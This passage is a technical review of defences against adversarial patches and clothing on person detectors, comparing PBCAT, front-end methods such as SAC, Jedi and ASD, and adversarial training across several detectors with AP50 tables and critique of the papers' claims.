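| Undefended | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS | 95.9 | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
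| PatchZero | 96.2 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Ad-YOLO | 90.0 | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| MTD | 92.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| AdvOD | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT beat the best front-end by 13 points against AdvPatch and by more than 50 against both kinds of clothing, where every front-end in the table scored below 5. It lost 0.8 points on clean photographs, less than Jedi or Ad-YOLO did. This loss isn't comparable with the much larger one in SAC's test, because that test covered all 80 COCO classes and this one covers only people.

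Two statements in *PBCAT* don't match these results. The paper names SAC as the best defence against AdvPatch among those without adversarial training, although Jedi scored 7.3 points higher. It also states that training against faint noise outperformed all of these defences. AdvOD, which was trained this way, outperformed them against clothing, but SAC and Jedi both beat it against AdvPatch.

### Why the results conflict

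The two tests gave conflicting results. In SAC's own COCO test, SAC restored 86% of the lost accuracy and adversarial training restored 12%. In *PBCAT*'s test against AdvPatch, SAC restored 34%, while the two adversarial training methods, AdvOD and PBCAT, restored 32% and 68%.

Liu and colleagues started from an ordinary detector and trained it for ten epochs. They acknowledge that longer training or better settings might have helped, but they lacked the computing resources. Their training took about 320 hours on ten GPUs, compared with 44 hours on eight newer ones for *PBCAT*. By reusing gradients, *PBCAT* made about 48 weight updates per training image, compared with ten in Liu and colleagues' training. How the computation was used therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount, although the 44 hours exclude the training of *PBCAT*'s adversarially trained backbone.

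That backbone may matter less for patches than for clothing. MTD, which did not have such a backbone, came within 1.5 points of AdvOD against AdvPatch, but against AdvTexture it scored 1.4 and AdvOD 30.5. The two methods differ in other ways too, so this is only a rough indication.

AdvPatch is universal, which makes it a weaker attack than Liu and colleagues' image-specific patches. *PBCAT* also includes a COCO test with an image-specific patch on each object, covering 1% to 5% of the object's box. AP50 over all classes was 18.4 without a defence, 30.7 with AdvOD and 37.8 with PBCAT. If the clean score was 62.2, as AdvOD's developers measured for an ordinary Faster R-CNN, then AdvOD recovered 28% of the lost AP50 and PBCAT 44%. Both shares are lower than against AdvPatch but well above the 12% in SAC's test. The training method and the type of patch probably both contributed to the better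 result.

Liu and colleagues trained SAC's segmenter, and Xu and colleagues trained PatchZero's, on attacks much like the ones in their tests. *PBCAT* uses SAC's released weights without retraining them on universal patches worn by people, and rebuilds PatchZero from its published description. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, retraining SAC on more varied patches improved it greatly, but the comparison in *PBCAT* doesn't show how well a retrained SAC or PatchZero would do. PBCAT's detector wasn't trained on AdvPatch or adversarial clothing either, so its score shows that it generalises well, although its developers seem to have chosen its settings using these attacks.

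Liu and colleagues put one patch at a random position in each image. Such a patch often covers background, so a front-end can remove it without hiding much of any object. In *PBCAT*, every person wears a patch or a whole adversarial outfit, and even a perfect mask over an outfit would hide most of the person. Retraining could therefore help front-ends against AdvPatch, but would help much less against adversarial clothing if the front-ends still blank out what they find.

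The adaptive attacks may also have been too weak for some front-ends. *PBCAT* reports nearly the same scores for SAC and Jedi as Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks on both left the mask out of the gradient. If *PBCAT*'s attacks on SAC and Jedi did the same, the PBCAT detector's lead over them is probably larger than the table suggests, because that detector faced exact gradients.

In all four papers, the team's own method did best overall. This can happen without any unfairness, because developers know how to tune their own method and usually have less time and experience with the alternatives. A comparison method's score is therefore weak evidence of how well that method can work. This applies to both the 18.6 for adversarial training in SAC's test and the 38.5 for PatchZero in *PBCAT*.

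### PBCAT on other detectors

*PBCAT* repeats its tests on FCOS, a one-stage detector, and DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector. The training patches for both could change each pixel by at most 32/255, half the limit for Faster R-CNN.

| AP50 under attack | Image-specific patches, COCO | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, undefended | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, AdvOD | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
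| FCOS, PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, undefended | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, AdvOD | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

The results on FCOS are less consistent than on Faster R-CNN. Against AdvPatch, AdvOD scored 24 points below the undefended detector, and PBCAT scored only 4.1 points above it. *PBCAT* emphasises its 28-point lead over AdvOD and doesn't discuss the undefended detector's score.

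The undefended score of 53.9 may be too high. Image-specific patches and clothing both did severe damage to the ordinary FCOS, so the optimiser may have failed to find an effective universal patch for it. Testing the ordinary FCOS with the patches made for the AdvOD version would help show whether this happened.

On DN-DETR, AdvOD gave no protection against clothing. PBCAT did as well against AdvCaT as it had on Faster R-CNN, but scored only 16.8 against AdvTexture. Its advantage over AdvOD on image-specific patches also shrank, from 7.1 points on Faster R-CNN to about one point on each of these detectors. The weaker training patches may explain this.

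AdvPatch patches made for one PBCAT-trained detector did less damage to the other two, which scored between 59.9 and 83.1. The attack would therefore be harder for someone who doesn't know which detector is in use.

### A front-end before an adversarially trained detector

The two approaches can work together, because a front-end changes the image and adversarial training changes the detector. Zhang and colleagues placed several front-ends in front of both an ordinary Faster R-CNN and one trained with AdvOD, and ran adaptive attacks on each combination. AdvTshirt, a patch on a T-shirt, covers more of the person than AdvPatch does.

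| Person AP50 | AdvPatch, ordinary | AdvPatch, AdvOD | AdvTshirt, ordinary | AdvTshirt, AdvOD | AdvTexture, ordinary | AdvTexture, AdvOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No front-end | 36.99 | 55.46 | 8.93 | 9.59 | 0.21 | 29.08 |
| SAC | 57.72 | 55.46 | 35.53 | 9.01 | 0.25 | 26.05 |
| Jedi | 64.40 | 72.04 | 27.36 | 30.17 | 2.30 | 28.59 |
| LGS | 24.76 | 63.27 | 3.51 | 35.41 | 3.91 | 44.63 |
| NAPGuard | 47.00 | 82.13 | 10.86 | 36.84 | 2.17 | 27.57 |
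| ASD | 58.78 | 88.00 | 60.16 | 62.04 | 15.86 | 70.08 |

Front-ends clearly did better than adversarial training against AdvTshirt. AdvOD raised the score by less than one point, while SAC raised it by 27 and ASD by 51. *PBCAT* reports good results against a smaller patch and against full outfits, but it doesn't include AdvTshirt, which falls between them in size.

How much a front-end helped depended heavily on the detector behind it. LGS made the ordinary detector worse against AdvPatch but improved the adversarially trained one by 8 points. NAPGuard added 10 points to the ordinary detector and 27 to the trained one. The likely reason is that patches need strong contrast to fool the trained detector, and that contrast makes them easier to find. This also explains ASD's success with the trained detector.

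SAC, by contrast, did not improve the adversarially trained detector. The detector's scores against AdvPatch with and without SAC are identical to two decimal places, so SAC's segmenter probably flagged almost nothing. SAC was trained on patches made for an ordinary detector, and patches that fool an adversarially trained one apparently look too different. Against both AdvPatch and AdvTshirt, SAC worked better with the ordinary detector than with the adversarially trained one, so combining two defences can be worse than using one.

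Zhang and colleagues did not test PBCAT, although four of them co-wrote *PBCAT*. The two papers' results are still fairly comparable, because both use the same attacks and kinds of test images, and their scores for the undefended detector and for AdvOD differ by less than 1.5 points.

| Person AP50 | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ASD with AdvOD | 88.00 | 70.08 | 54.64 |
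| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| FCOS, ASD with AdvOD | 77.52 | 66.60 | 31.77 |

The combination did better in five of the six comparisons, even though AdvOD alone is much weaker than PBCAT. ASD also shows that a front-end can help against clothing, perhaps because it blurs the suspicious area instead of blanking it out. But Zhang and colleagues designed the adaptive attacks on their own defence, and another group might find stronger ones. The papers also share authors, so their close agreement is not independent confirmation.

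Combining ASD with AdvOD training was less convincing on YOLOv8. Zhang and colleagues replaced the detector's usual backbone for this training because accuracy and robustness conflicted severely. The trained detector still reached an AP50 of only 66.25 on clean INRIA photographs, compared with 95.96 for Faster R-CNN. Adding ASD raised its AP50 against AdvPatch from 38.32 to 60.49 but lowered its clean AP50 slightly, to 64.70.

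One result on YOLOv8 also casts doubt on the attacks. Against AdvTshirt, the trained detector scored 43.50 on its own and 22.20 with SAC in front, although SAC didn't change its score on clean images. SAC may have masked parts of people as well as patches. Or the attack on the detector alone may have stopped before finding the most harmful patch, which would make 43.50 too high.

### Printed patches and clothes

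Tests with printed attacks also give conflicting results. On videos of people in adversarial clothes, Zhang and colleagues found that the AdvOD detector alone had an AP50 of 99.01 against AdvTexture and 100 against AdvCaT. Jedi, the best front-end overall on an ordinary detector, scored lower against both. Neither kind of defence faced adaptive attacks, so adversarial training's advantage against clothing isn't due only to how well the testers attacked the front-ends.

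On the APRICOT photographs, Liu and colleagues found the opposite. SAC lowered the rate of successful targeted attacks, while their adversarially trained detector had a slightly higher rate than the undefended one. They suggest that the photographs differ too much from the COCO images they trained the detector on. The APRICOT patches also create false objects, whereas the clothes hide people, and the same detector had done poorly in their digital tests. These comparisons include no published APRICOT score for AdvOD or PBCAT, so it is unclear whether better training would also help against appearing attacks.

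### The cost of combining them

ASD runs the detector four times per image, which increased the running time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds in Zhang and colleagues' test. A simpler version that runs the detector once took 23.3 milliseconds and scored 78.91 against AdvPatch with the AdvOD detector, about the same as PBCAT. The full version scored 9 points higher but took more than twice as long.

The combination seems to lose no accuracy on clean INRIA images, where it scores 96.12, but this score covers only people. Zhang and colleagues also report that mAP on COCO, averaged over stricter overlap thresholds, fell from 37.4 to 34.9.

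Placing ASD before a PBCAT-trained detector is an obvious next test, but the combined gain may not equal the sum of the separate gains. PBCAT trains the detector on visible patches as well as faint noise, so the patterns that still fool it may differ from those that fool AdvOD, and they may be easier or harder for ASD to detect.
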